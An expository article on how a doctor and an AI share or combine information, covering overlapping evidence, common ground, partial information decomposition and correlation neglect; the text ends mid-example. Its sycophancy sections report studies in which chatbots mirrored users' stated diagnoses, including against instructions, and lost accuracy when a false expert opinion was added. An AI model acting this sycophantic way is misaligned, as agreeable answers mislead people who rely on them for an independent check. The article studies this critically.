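# Redundancy and Synergy in Human-AI Collaboration: When Shared Ground Helps and When It Produces Echo Chambers

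## What it means for a person and an AI to share or combine information

In the simplest case of human-AI collaboration, a person and an AI system both contribute to a judgment, and the person makes the final decision. The AI's contribution can repeat information the person already had, add to it, or combine with it to produce information that neither had alone. It can also be the person's own opinion reworded. These cases are hard for an observer to tell apart because the person and the AI may end up agreeing in all of them. Researchers study them using ideas from information theory, decision theory, and the psychology of conversation.

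### One doctor and three versions of an assistant

A doctor is using a chest X-ray to decide whether a patient has pneumonia, and her diagnostic AI processes only that same X-ray. If both conclude that the patient has pneumonia, they may well be relying on the same white patch in the left lung, in which case their agreement adds little to what the patch already showed. A person and an AI have overlapping evidence when they base their views on some of the same facts. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared X-ray as an example of how an AI can be useful in itself but nearly worthless to an expert. A radiologist who has read the X-ray well gains almost nothing from a second summary of it, though someone who cannot read X-rays gains a good deal from the system.

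In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) refined their earlier measure of overlap. They treat evidence as a set of "cues", small units such as a physical principle or a telling feature of one answer. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the AI's answer rests on ten cues and the doctor found seven of them herself, λ is 0.7. Because λ is a share of the AI's cues and not the doctor's, the same AI can overlap heavily with a specialist and hardly at all with a first-year student. Nobody can count cues in a real diagnosis, so a researcher has to infer λ from how closely the person's evidence correlates with the AI's when the true answer is held fixed.

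If the AI searches the patient's old records, which the doctor has not opened, instead of processing the film, their evidence hardly overlaps and their agreement means much more. In a similar example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one patient in a thousand, and the doctor and the AI each catch 70% of true cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A positive flag from either one alone raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two positive flags based on separate evidence raise it to 83.1%. If the AI's flag merely duplicated the doctor's, the probability would stay at 6.5%, but a doctor who mistook the duplicate for an independent opinion would still believe it was 83.1%. Researchers call this mistake correlation neglect, which means treating two sources that share evidence as independent and so counting the evidence twice.

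The human may also be the one with extra information. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with professional radiologists, who may have contextual information that the AI lacks. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes the resulting data set as covering 227 radiologists and 324 chest X-rays, with AI assistance and the patient's clinical history each provided for only some readings. On average, the contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions did not. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement from the predictions to how the radiologists used them.

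The doctor can use old records only if she understands what the AI reports about them. If the output is "opacity, 0.8", she has to know whether 0.8 is a probability or a severity score, and whether "opacity" refers to today's film or to one from 2019. She and the AI need common ground, which *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Ken and Maggy each believe that they are meeting at noon, but this is common ground only if each also assumes that the other believes it. Two parties can therefore rely on identical evidence and have no common ground. They can also have plenty of common ground and no evidence in common, which is what the doctor would want from the assistant that searches the records.

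A small failure of this kind turned up in a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy American physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4 in the winter of 2024–25. In one case the system reported that the patient had a fever. The description gave a temperature of 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F, and mentioned only that the patient felt feverish. Doctor and system had the same text in front of them, so evidence was not the problem. They differed over what a word meant, and one physician noticed and corrected it. (Whether software can hold its half of a mutual belief is a fair question. For the doctor's purposes it is enough that the system's outputs follow the meaning she intends, and that she has good grounds for relying on this.)

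In the last version, the AI has the X-ray again, but the doctor types that she thinks it is pneumonia before asking for the AI's opinion. The AI answers pneumonia. They may agree because both read the same X-ray, or the AI may be mirroring, which means that its output depends on the view the user has stated or implied and repeats it. A single answer is not enough to tell which. The doctor could test this by submitting the same X-ray with a different stated opinion, since the AI's answer would change to match hers if it were mirroring and stay the same if it were based on the X-ray.

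Everett and colleagues made a rough comparison of this sort using two arms of their trial. In one arm, the AI answered before the physician, and in the other, the physician's diagnoses were entered first. They drew 29 cases from each arm, matched by case description. The AI's output included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when it had the physician's list, even though it had been instructed to disregard that list. The analysis was not planned in advance, and 3% of 29 is a single case, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is hard to dismiss.

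*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) tested five widely used chatbots on 200 dental and jaw cases, first with a neutral prompt and later, in a fresh session, with an added sentence saying that a radiologist had endorsed a particular wrong diagnosis. The chatbots' accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 65.0% with the neutral prompt and from 28.5% to 44.0% with the false opinion. The added sentence attributed the opinion to an unnamed radiologist, not to the user. The researchers also left the chatbots' extended reasoning modes off, so the figures describe quick default answers from spring 2026. Some deference would be reasonable, since a radiologist's opinion is evidence and a human colleague would also give it weight, but an answer that already incorporates a doctor's opinion cannot serve as a check on it.

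The distinction between overlapping evidence, common ground and mirroring is a way of organising the material, not an established taxonomy. Everyday words such as "shared" or "aligned" can cover any of the three, and the technical vocabulary is not much more precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* warns about confusing terms and, for most of the entry, treats "mutual" as a narrower notion than "shared". *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) uses "redundancy" for duplicated information and also, when describing groups of AI agents, for alignment on a common goal. The distinction matters because the three affect advice differently. More common ground usually makes advice easier to use, more overlapping evidence makes it less informative, and mirroring makes it less informative while giving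 the impression of support.

### Signals, targets and bits

We need a unit to measure how much less informative something is. A signal is anything the doctor or the AI contributes, such as an observation, an answer, or a recommendation. The target is the fact or outcome the signal bears on, in this case whether the patient has pneumonia.

A coin will do for the arithmetic. Someone tosses a fair coin and covers it with a cup, and the target is the face that lies up. Entropy measures the uncertainty about a target before any signal arrives. For possible outcomes y with probabilities p(y),

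H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

and for the fair coin this comes to exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because "heads" is already a good guess.

A friend now peeks under the cup and reports the face, but she misreads it one time in ten. After her report the listener is in the same position as with the lopsided coin: one face has a probability of 90%, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. Her report has removed the other 0.53 bits. That reduction is the mutual information between the signal S and the target,

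I(S;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|S),

where H(Y|S) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the signal is in. A friend who guesses without looking supplies 0 bits. A friend who is reliably wrong supplies the full 1 bit, provided the listener is aware of her habit. And a friend who hears the listener's own guess and repeats it adds nothing to what the listener had, however confident she sounds.

Mutual information is directly linked to decision quality. Amin and colleagues define the value of a signal as the largest reduction in expected loss that a decision-maker could get from it. When the decision is a probability forecast of a yes-or-no event, and the loss is the standard logarithmic penalty for putting low probability on what then happens, this value equals the mutual information. For other kinds of loss, the value takes other forms. It is always an upper limit, because it assumes that the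 person uses the signal perfectly. Bits also don't measure how much is at stake. The presence or absence of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand has only about 0.01 bits of entropy, even though missing the disease may be fatal.

Riedl and Rosas set out the standard terms for how information about a target divides between two signals. Redundancy is information that both signals carry, as when two friends peek at the same coin and see it equally clearly. Unique information is carried by only one signal. If there are two coins under two cups and each friend looks under a different cup, each has unique information. Synergy, the least intuitive of the three, is information available only from both signals together. Suppose one friend looks at the covered coin and writes down its face, but first tosses a second coin in secret and, if it lands tails, writes the opposite of what she saw.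 The other friend knows only the result of the secret toss. The note alone leaves the odds for the covered coin at fifty-fifty, as does the toss result alone, but together they determine which face is up.

### Better than whom?

Riedl and Rosas complain that "synergy" has become an umbrella term in AI research, covering interactions between components inside a model, the gains of groups of agents over single ones, and the effects of prompting and learning when people use AI. In studies of human-AI teams, it often means that the team performed better than its members. The better word for that is "complementarity", which Amin and colleagues use when a person with AI assistance outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Their term "augmentation" requires only that the person does better with the AI than without it. The opposite of augmentation is "impairment", and they use "automation"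 for cases where the AI alone does best.

Invented scores show how these come apart. Each row gives the percentage of cases diagnosed correctly.

| Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 85 | 80 | Augmented, not complementary |
| 70 | 85 | 90 | Augmented and complementary |
| 70 | 60 | 66 | Impaired |

In the top row, the doctor gains ten points with the AI's help, which would count as a success in a study that compared her only with her unaided self. But the patients would have done better still with the AI's answer alone. Whether that counts against the arrangement depends on what else the doctor is there to do, such as take responsibility or catch a rare disaster that an average score hides. To show that the team did better than either would alone, and not just that the AI helped the doctor, a study must also score the AI by itself.

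In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second. The AI alone averaged 87%. The difference between the assisted physicians and the AI alone was not statistically significant, and the AI's average rests on only 30 responses, so the trial does not establish that the physicians lowered the AI's performance. The trial gives clear evidence of augmentation, because physicians scored higher with the AI than without it, but no evidence of complementarity, because they did not outscore the AI alone.

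Informational synergy is a property of the signals, while complementarity is a result that a particular person and system may or may not achieve, so either can occur without the other. If the doctor examines only the lungs and the AI only the heart, and they are scored on getting both right, together they beat either alone by pooling unique information. This involves no synergy in the ordinary sense of the definition, though some of the formal measures classify even this simple case differently. Conversely, signals can hold synergy that nobody extracts. The two friends with the secret toss have the answer between them, but they will do no better than chance if they never share what they know.

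### Sycophancy and echo chambers

If a user asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer, "or is it just me?", it will probably agree, as it will if the user asks whether they are getting shorter. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives this example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or balanced.

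Sycophancy is closely related to mirroring, but the phrase "at the expense of" distinguishes them. An assistant that drafts emails in the user's own style mirrors her without making anyone worse off. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, treat sycophancy as excessive mirroring and distinguish two forms. In agreement sycophancy, the model is overly affirming or flattering. In perspective sycophancy, it frames information from the user's point of view, for instance by explaining a news story through her politics, without saying that she is right. Jain and colleagues concede that when such framing becomes excessive is a normative question, so the line between sycophancy and welcome personalisation is hard to draw. It is easier to draw for the doctor, because there is a fact about the patient's lungs and agreement that departs from it does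 harm.

A person is in an echo chamber when she mostly encounters her own view again and becomes more certain or more extreme as a result. Sycophancy, by contrast, describes a model's behavior, and a user who dismisses a flattering answer is not in an echo chamber. Only experiments can settle whether agreeable assistants do make people more certain or more extreme.

The term "echo chamber" comes from the study of partisan media and, later, of social media feeds, where the effect arises from selecting among existing material. Batista and Griffiths cite the example of someone worried about coffee who searches for "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects" and gets pages about risks. The query has filtered what other people already wrote. A language model, they point out, generates its content on demand. A feed can return only views that somebody has published, so a person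 with an odd theory will find few people who share it, and those few will disagree with her about the details. An assistant can write a fluent case for a theory that nobody else holds, fitted to her own wording and revised after each objection. It can write the case against just as easily, but the user or the system's designer has to ask for it.

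## Dividing joint information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts

Mutual information can measure how much a doctor and her AI jointly know about a diagnosis, but it does not separate what they duplicate from what each adds. In *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, Williams and Beer (2010) proposed a method to separate these, which they called partial information decomposition. Their example was a set of neurons responding to a stimulus, but the mathematics applies to any signals and any target.

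### Three equations for four unknowns

Call the doctor's signal S₁, the AI's signal S₂ and the diagnosis Y. The chain rule of information theory splits their joint information in two:

I(S₁,S₂;Y) = I(S₁;Y) + I(S₂;Y|S₁).

Here I(S₁;Y) is what the doctor's signal reveals alone, and I(S₂;Y|S₁) is what the AI's signal adds for someone who already has the doctor's. The second term combines two kinds of help. The old records that she has not opened are informative whether or not anyone has looked at the X-ray, while the result of a secret coin toss is informative only with the note that it unscrambles. A hospital deciding whether to buy the AI might need only the total, since it is the most information the AI could contribute to this doctor. I(S₁;Y) is also a mixture, of information the AI has too and information it lacks.

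Williams and Beer divide the total into redundancy (Red), the unique information of each signal (Unq₁ and Unq₂) and synergy (Syn):

I(S₁;Y) = Red + Unq₁

I(S₂;Y) = Red + Unq₂

I(S₁,S₂;Y) = Red + Unq₁ + Unq₂ + Syn.

Given enough cases, a researcher can estimate the three quantities on the left, but the right-hand sides contain four unknowns, so the equations can't determine them all. For example, if we subtract 0.1 bits from each unique part and add 0.1 bits to both redundancy and synergy, all three equations still hold. The researcher therefore has to define one of the parts separately, and most choose redundancy.

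The equations do fix the difference between redundancy and synergy, which equals I(S₁;Y) + I(S₂;Y) − I(S₁,S₂;Y). Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shannon invariants* that this difference is the same however one defines the parts. Earlier researchers often used it as their only measure of how signals interact, and Williams and Beer objected that it confounds redundancy with synergy. A toy example from Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, shows the problem and is retold here with coins. Three coins lie under cups. The doctor sees the first coin, the second coin, and a report of the third that a secret toss may have reversed. The AI sees the second coin and the result of the toss. The first coin gives the doctor 1 bit of unique information, the second gives the pair 1 bit of redundancy,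 and the third gives them 1 bit of synergy. Redundancy minus synergy is therefore zero, as it would be if the pair had neither.

### Three examples with two fair bits

The simplest definition of redundancy is the minimum-mutual-information rule:

Red = min{I(S₁;Y), I(S₂;Y)}.

Two signals cannot share more information than the less informative one has, and the rule assumes that they share exactly that much. Riedl and Rosas describe this rule as a common choice. Williams and Beer used a finer version, which takes the minimum separately for each possible outcome of the target and then averages those minimums.

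Suppose each signal is one bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the AI's bit is a copy of the doctor's and both equal the target, each signal alone supplies 1 bit of information about the target, and so do the two together. The rule gives 1 bit of redundant information and no unique or synergistic information.

Now suppose the two bits are independent and the target is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. As with the secret toss, neither bit alone gives any information about the target, but together they determine it. Redundancy and unique information are both 0, and synergy is 1 bit.

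The third example uses AND, where the target is 1 only if both bits are 1. Suppose patients are in danger only if they take both of two drugs, and half of all patients take each drug, independently of the other. The doctor knows about one drug and the AI about the other. A quarter of patients are in danger, so the uncertainty about danger is 0.811 bits, and the two signals together remove all of it. The doctor's signal alone identifies half of the patients as safe, because they do not take the drug she knows about. The other half have a 50% chance of being in danger, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.5 bits, so her signal supplies 0.311 bits, and by symmetry the AI's signal supplies the same. The rule gives 0.311 bits of redundancy, no unique information, and 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits of synergy.

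| Target | Each signal alone | Both together | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |

Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the rule can find redundancy between uncorrelated signals, such as facts about two unrelated drugs. They distinguish redundancy that comes from correlation between the signals from "mechanistic" redundancy, which comes from the way the signals determine the target. This makes some sense, because if a patient takes neither drug, the doctor's signal is enough to show that she is safe, and so is the AI's. The two signals duplicate each other for that patient, even though knowing whether someone takes one drug doesn't help predict whether they take the other.

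### What copies are good for

If the AI goes offline, the doctor keeps all of the redundant information but loses all of the synergy. Gutknecht and colleagues observe that, with two sources, redundancy is the only part that remains available whichever source is lost. Errors have a similar effect. Suppose the AI reports its bit wrongly one time in ten. In the copied-bit example the doctor's own bit still gives the answer, but in the exclusive-or example the pair's information falls from 1 bit to 0.53. Engineers install duplicate sensors to guard against such losses and errors. A second reader of the same X-ray can be worth paying for, even though she rarely sees anything new, because she may catch the white patch if the doctor is tired and misses it.

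Redundancy uses up capacity, though. Two copied bits can answer only one yes-or-no question, while two independent bits can answer one each and, in combination, a third about whether they match. Ten independent bits can answer ten questions individually and another 1,013 exclusive-or questions in combinations of two or more. Riedl and Rosas call this the efficiency of synergy and contrast it with synergy's fragility, since each combined answer fails if any contributing bit is missing.

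Identical partners have no access to that efficiency. Halder and colleagues give a short proof, in a study of repetitive reasoning by language models. The chain rule and the three equations together imply that

I(S₂;Y|S₁) = Unq₂ + Syn.

If S₂ is identical to S₁, then someone who has S₁ learns nothing from S₂, and the left side is 0. Neither part on the right can be negative, so both must be 0. The same argument with the signals exchanged shows that Unq₁ is also 0, so only redundancy is left. The proof holds for any definition of redundancy under which no part can be negative.

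It also covers more than exact copies. If an assistant's answer depends only on the view the doctor typed, then S₂ is a function of S₁, and I(S₂;Y|S₁) is 0 however much the assistant rewords or elaborates. Such an assistant adds neither unique information nor synergy. This is the limiting case, because real assistants that mirror their users also draw on what they learned in training. Riedl and Rosas accordingly list differentiation between the parts of a system as a requirement for synergy. Differentiation doesn't guarantee synergy, however, since the doctor who examines only the lungs and the AI that examines only the heart differ completely and still pool only unique information.

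### Foragers and card players

In two small studies, researchers at the Honda Research Institute Europe tried to use synergy to measure cooperation. They wanted to help design machines that work with people, but all the players in both studies were programs.

Wollstadt and Krüger (2022), in *Quantifying Cooperation Between Artificial Agents Using Information Theory*, defined cooperation as coordinated work on interdependent subtasks that makes each agent's actions more effective. They looked for it in a simple game where agents move around a grid collecting food. Each agent and food item has a level, and an agent can collect an item only if its level, or the combined level of agents collecting together, is high enough. The researchers varied the share of food that required joint collection from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. They compared agents that moved at random, selfish agents that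 always went for the nearest visible food, and cooperative agents that went for food near the centre of the group and within its combined level. They measured the synergistic information that two agents' actions (the signals) provided about the total food collected so far (the target). Synergy was significantly higher for the cooperative agents than for the random or selfish ones, and the gap was larger when more of the food required joint collection.

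A rule that two agents must collect an item together works much like AND, so the game itself can create synergy between agents who pay no attention to each other. A high synergy figure for one pair is therefore weak evidence that the measure picks up something about behavior. The evidence is better when the cooperative pair has a higher figure than a pair using another strategy in the same game.

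In *Hanabi*, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Wollstadt, Krüger and Wiebel-Herboth (2023), in *Quantifying Cooperation Between Rule-Based Hanabi Agents Using Information Theory*, simulated 1,000 games in each of several settings, using five agents that followed fixed rules. The two signals were the type of move an agent made (a hint, a discard or a played card) and the type of move its partner made next. The target was whether the partner's move resulted in an error, no point or a point. When each agent played with a copy of itself, synergy as a share of total information correlated with the average score at r = 0.90. When the most successful agent, Piers, played with the others, the correlation was 0.99.

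These correlations are striking, but each rests on a handful of averages because there were only five agents to compare. The score and the target both count points, so some relationship between them is unsurprising. Wollstadt and colleagues concede that synergy offers little insight here beyond the score itself. They expect it to be more useful where success is a poor measure of cooperation, for example if users find one assistant more pleasant to work with than another that performs equally well.

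A third comparison hints at such a use. The researchers paired a strong agent with a weak one and measured synergy separately for the outcomes of each agent's moves. Synergy was higher for the weak agent's moves. They interpret this as the stronger player giving more help than it received, which a joint score could not have shown. Copies of the same program also produced synergy in this game. This is consistent with the proof about identical partners, because the proof concerns identical signals, and two copies of a program that see different cards make different moves.

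### Rival definitions of redundancy

The foraging study and the *Hanabi* study calculated synergy with different definitions, so their figures are not comparable with each other. This is a problem throughout the field. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, worked out the full range of answers for two signals on the condition that no part is negative. Redundancy can be no larger than the minimum-mutual-information rule makes it. It can be no smaller than the difference between redundancy and synergy that the equations fix, or than 0 if that difference is negative. For AND, the range is wide:

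| Definition of redundancy | Redundant | Unique to each signal | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| Dependency-constraint measure | 0.082 | 0.229 | 0.271 |
| Minimum mutual information | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |

Van Santen and colleagues consider both ends of the range defensible, because the three measured quantities don't determine whether the 0.311 bits in one signal have the same content as the 0.311 bits in the other. For the copied bit and exclusive-or, the range shrinks to a point, so all nonnegative definitions agree. This happens only when one signal is uninformative about the target on its own or adds nothing to the other. Textbook examples like these are therefore a poor guide to how much the choice of definition matters, since a doctor and an AI worth studying will usually each have something to add.

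The minimum-mutual-information rule has a worse problem than the AND case. In the earlier example of two coins under two cups, with both faces as the target, each friend supplies 1 bit that the other lacks, for a total of 2. The rule compares amounts of information without considering what the information is about, so it takes the smaller of 1 and 1 and reports 1 bit of redundancy, even though the friends have seen different coins. It then has to report 1 bit of synergy to bring the total to 2.

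Kolchinsky (2026), in *Redundancy and Synergy in Multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell Order*, found the same fault in a version with continuous measurements. Two sources each observed a different, independent feature of the target with some noise, and the rule counted all of their information as redundant. He prefers to define redundancy as the most information one could have without outperforming any single source on any decision problem. This definition gives zero redundancy for his two sources, and still does when he adds a third that observes a blend of both features. Each of the five rival definitions he tested failed at least one of these two cases. The simple rule remains safe in some settings. Kolchinsky notes that a broad class of definitions reduces to it when there are two sources, the target is a single number, and everything follows the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution.

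The drawback of his own definition is that the parts no longer have to add up to the total. He accepts this, and argues that insisting they add up caused the trouble.

### Results that rule out a perfect definition

Several proofs show that no definition can have all the properties researchers have wanted, so the disagreement cannot be settled by finding one that does.

Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, proved an early impossibility result for three signals. Suppose the doctor and the AI each have an independent fair bit, a colleague has the exclusive-or of the two, and the target consists of all three bits. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the target contains only 2 bits of information, yet each signal supplies 1 bit about it. The three contributions add up to more than the total, so if no part is negative, some information must be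 redundant. But any two of the signals are independent and together make up the whole target. If two such signals are required to share no information about the target, no two of the three can share any, which is a contradiction.

Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, showed that this contradiction follows from weaker assumptions than its discoverers used. They also found a contradiction that arises with only two signals if the decomposition must keep three properties of ordinary mutual information. The first is that no part is negative. The second is that relabelling or reordering the target changes nothing. The third is a chain rule for targets, which means that redundancy about a two-part target equals redundancy about one part plus redundancy about the other once the first is known.

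An example with two coins breaks this. Suppose Ann and Ben each know only the face of their own coin, and let the target be the face of Ann's coin together with whether the two coins match. Start with the face of Ann's coin. Ben knows nothing about it, so they share no information, and once it is known, Ann's coin adds nothing about whether the coins match. Total redundancy is 0. Now start with whether the coins match. Neither friend can tell from one coin, so again they share no information. But once it is known whether the coins match, either friend's coin reveals Ann's face, which gives 1 bit of redundancy. The total therefore depends on the order in which the same facts are considered. Matthias and colleagues prove that any two of the three properties can hold together, so a researcher has to decide which to give up. They compare this to Arrow's theorem, the result that no ranked voting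 system can meet every one of a set of reasonable conditions.

For three or more signals, the difficulty may come from the structure of the decomposition rather than the choice of properties. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, constructed two systems whose corresponding parts are the same size but whose total information differs. No formula could therefore recover the total from the parts, however redundancy is defined. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, a 2025 paper, attributes the problem to the standard scheme counting some synergy more than once. In the example with the doctor, the AI and the colleague, the scheme yields three parts of 1 bit each, although the total is 2 bits.

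The contradictions for three signals do not affect one doctor working with one AI, unless she consults a colleague or a second AI. The contradiction that Matthias and colleagues found can affect them, but their example depends on a target with two parts, and a single yes-or-no diagnosis has only one. The ambiguity in the AND example is harder to avoid because it needs only two signals and a yes-or-no target.

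### Data, targets and the case for a scaffold

Even with an agreed definition, estimating the parts takes a lot of data, because the researcher needs to know how often each combination of the two signals and the target occurs. If the doctor and the AI each choose among 20 diagnoses, and the true diagnosis is also one of those 20, there are 8,000 combinations. A trial with a few hundred cases would leave most of them empty, and small samples tend to make signals look more informative than they are. Free-text answers have to be sorted into categories first, which adds more error. The number of parts also grows quickly, from 4 with two signals to 18 with three and 166 with four, and Riedl and Rosas regard the full calculation as intractable with six or more.

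Gutknecht and colleagues offer a simpler summary that needs no definition of redundancy. They add the information each signal supplies alone and divide by the joint information, which gives the average number of single signals from which a piece of the information is available. The result is 2 for the copied bit, 0 for exclusive-or and about 0.77 for AND. A second measure, the average number of signals whose loss would destroy a piece of the information, is 0, 2 and about 1.23 for the same examples. These measures show whether a pair of signals leans toward redundancy or synergy, but because they are averages, a pair with much of both can look like a pair with only unique information.

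The results also depend on the target. In the example of the two friends and their coins, all of the information is unique to Ann if the target is the face of her coin, and all of it is synergistic if the target is whether the coins match. If the target is whether both coins show heads, the result is the disputed split for AND. So no pair of sources is redundant or synergistic in general. Williams and Beer noted from the start that the analysis changes with the variable of interest. In medicine, a researcher could choose either the patient's actual condition or the doctor's final decision as the target. An AI that regularly talked the doctor into the same mistake would be highly informative about her decision, so a researcher using that target would measure the AI's influence and could mistake it for help.

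Riedl and Rosas accept most of these limits. They write that the theory does not dictate the parts, the target, the timescale or the definition of redundancy, and that researchers should justify their choices and check whether the results hold under different ones. But they reply that the decomposition is valuable as a "conceptual scaffold" even where nobody can compute it. Simpler measures conflate different phenomena, whereas researchers can use the four parts of the decomposition to identify which alternative explanations a claim of synergy has to exclude. Riedl and Rosas apply it this way to test results from people working with an AI, arguing that the three parts other than synergy are too small to account for the improvement.

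This is a persuasive argument for the vocabulary. The difference between old records and a second reading of the same X-ray is real, and the doctor can act on it without calculating any bits. But Riedl and Rosas also want the decomposition to supply a precise, falsifiable test, under which a system's behavior counts as emergent only if it carries synergistic information. The result of that test can depend on the definition of synergy. For the two coins under two cups, the minimum-mutual-information rule gives 1 bit of synergy and Kolchinsky's definition gives 0. Van Santen and colleagues show that the minimum-mutual-information rule, which is the popular choice, gives the largest synergy of any nonnegative definition. It is safer to report the smallest synergy that the equations allow, which is the joint information minus the sum of what each signal supplies alone, or 0 if that is negative.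 This is 0.189 bits for AND and 0 for the two coins.

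## How overlapping evidence can turn useful advice into worse decisions

The four information parts describe what two signals contain, but not what the doctor does with them. AI advice sometimes makes people's decisions worse, even though in principle an extra signal can't hurt a doctor, because she can always ignore it. The Bayesian model by Amin and colleagues offers one explanation, which is that the AI repeats evidence the doctor already has and she counts it twice.

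### What the AI adds for someone who already has an opinion

The model starts from the value of a signal, v(S), the most that the signal could reduce expected loss. (A loss is a penalty for a decision, given what turns out to be true.) Let H be the doctor's signal and A the AI's. The marginal value of the AI's signal to the doctor is

v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H),

which is the most that her loss could fall if she were already making the best use of what she knew.

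A hospital shopping for diagnostic software usually sees benchmark scores for the AI alone, which are closer to v(A). Amin and colleagues prove that v(A|H) can be any multiple of v(A), from zero upward, so the hospital can't tell from the benchmark how much its doctors would gain. A new version may score higher only because it is better at finding the white patch that the doctor would have spotted anyway.

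Under the logarithmic penalty, where value equals mutual information, the marginal value is the AI's unique information plus the synergy. The AI's value on its own is its unique information plus the redundancy. Subtracting one from the other gives

v(A|H) − v(A) = Syn − Red.

The left side also equals v(A,H) − v(A) − v(H). So under this loss, the two signals together are worth more than the sum of their separate values exactly when synergy exceeds redundancy. This holds for every definition of redundancy.

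This link does not hold for other losses. In the rare-disease example, one flag meant a 6.5% chance of disease and two independent flags meant 83.1%. Suppose the hospital treats only patients who are more likely than not to be sick, and counts each missed case and each needless treatment as one error. Out of a million patients, 1,000 are sick. With only one signal, the hospital treats nobody and makes 1,000 errors, the same as with no signal. With both, it treats the patients flagged twice, who include 490 of the sick and about 100 healthy people, and makes about 610 errors, 390 fewer than with either signal alone.

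Amin and colleagues call such cases synergy in decision value, but they can occur even when informational synergy does not exceed redundancy. Each flag supplies 0.0037 bits and the two together supply 0.0067, which is less than the sum, so redundancy exceeds synergy. The extra decision value arises because the combined evidence clears the treatment threshold and a single flag does not.

### The penalty for misuse

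How much of the marginal value the doctor captures depends on how she uses the advice. Amin and colleagues express this as an identity:

(loss of the doctor alone) − (loss of the doctor with AI) = v(A|H) − penalty.

The penalty is the average distance, measured by the loss function, between her decision and the best decision anyone could have made from the same two signals. This holds for squared error, logarithmic loss and all other Bregman losses.

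Part of the identity is true by definition, since the doctor's actual gain is the best possible gain (the marginal value) minus whatever she fails to capture (the penalty). The theorem also shows that, for these losses, the penalty depends only on how far her decisions are from the best ones. Advice makes her worse off when the penalty is larger than the marginal value. Both can increase when the AI is more informative, because the doctor has more information to benefit from or misuse.

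### Building the signals from cues

Amin and colleagues model where the overlap comes from to find out when the penalty outweighs the benefit. They make the target a number, such as the volume of fluid around a patient's lung, and use squared error as the loss. Before the doctor sees any evidence, their beliefs about the number follow a normal distribution with mean μ_0 and variance 1/τ_0. The precision τ_0 is the inverse of the variance, so a higher precision means a sharper estimate.

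The evidence is a large pool of cues. Each cue is the true number plus independent Gaussian noise, and all cues are equally noisy. The doctor averages some of these cues into an estimate, H, with precision τ_H. The AI averages its own cues into an estimate, A, with precision τ_A. Doubling the number of cues doubles the precision, so a more capable AI is one with more cues.

Some cues belong to both. The overlap coefficient λ, the share of the AI's cues that the doctor already has, turns out to equal a statistical quantity:

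λ = Cov(H,A|Y) / Var(H|Y).

Noise in the shared cues affects both estimates, so when the doctor's estimate is too high, the AI's tends to be too high as well. The covariance measures this tendency with the true number Y held fixed.

A doctor who knew λ could use it to strip out the repetition. The AI's estimate can be written as

A = λH + (1 − λ)Ã,

where Ã is a fresh signal whose errors are unrelated to hers. Its precision is

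τ̃ = (1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H).

If she used the advice this way, her loss would fall from 1/(τ_0 + τ_H) to 1/(τ_0 + τ_H + τ̃). A stronger AI would always help her more. Greater overlap or greater expertise on her part would always reduce the benefit, but the AI could never make her decisions worse.

### Counting the same cue twice

Now suppose the doctor neglects the correlation. She knows how precise each estimate is, but she believes that her errors and the AI's are unrelated. She therefore does what would be right for independent sources and weights everything by its precision:

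estimate = (τ_0μ_0 + τ_H H + τ_A A) / T, with T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A.

Her error is the same weighted average of three errors: that of her starting belief, that of her own evidence and that of the AI. If all three were independent, her expected squared error would be 1/T. But the last two have a covariance of λ/τ_H. Squaring the sum produces an extra term, 2 × τ_H × τ_A × λ/τ_H, which simplifies to 2λτ_A. Dividing by T² gives

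loss = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

The first term is the variance of her final beliefs, so it is also the loss she expects. The second term is therefore the exact size of her overconfidence.

Suppose τ_0 and τ_H are both 1 and λ is 0.67, meaning the doctor already has two-thirds of the AI's cues.

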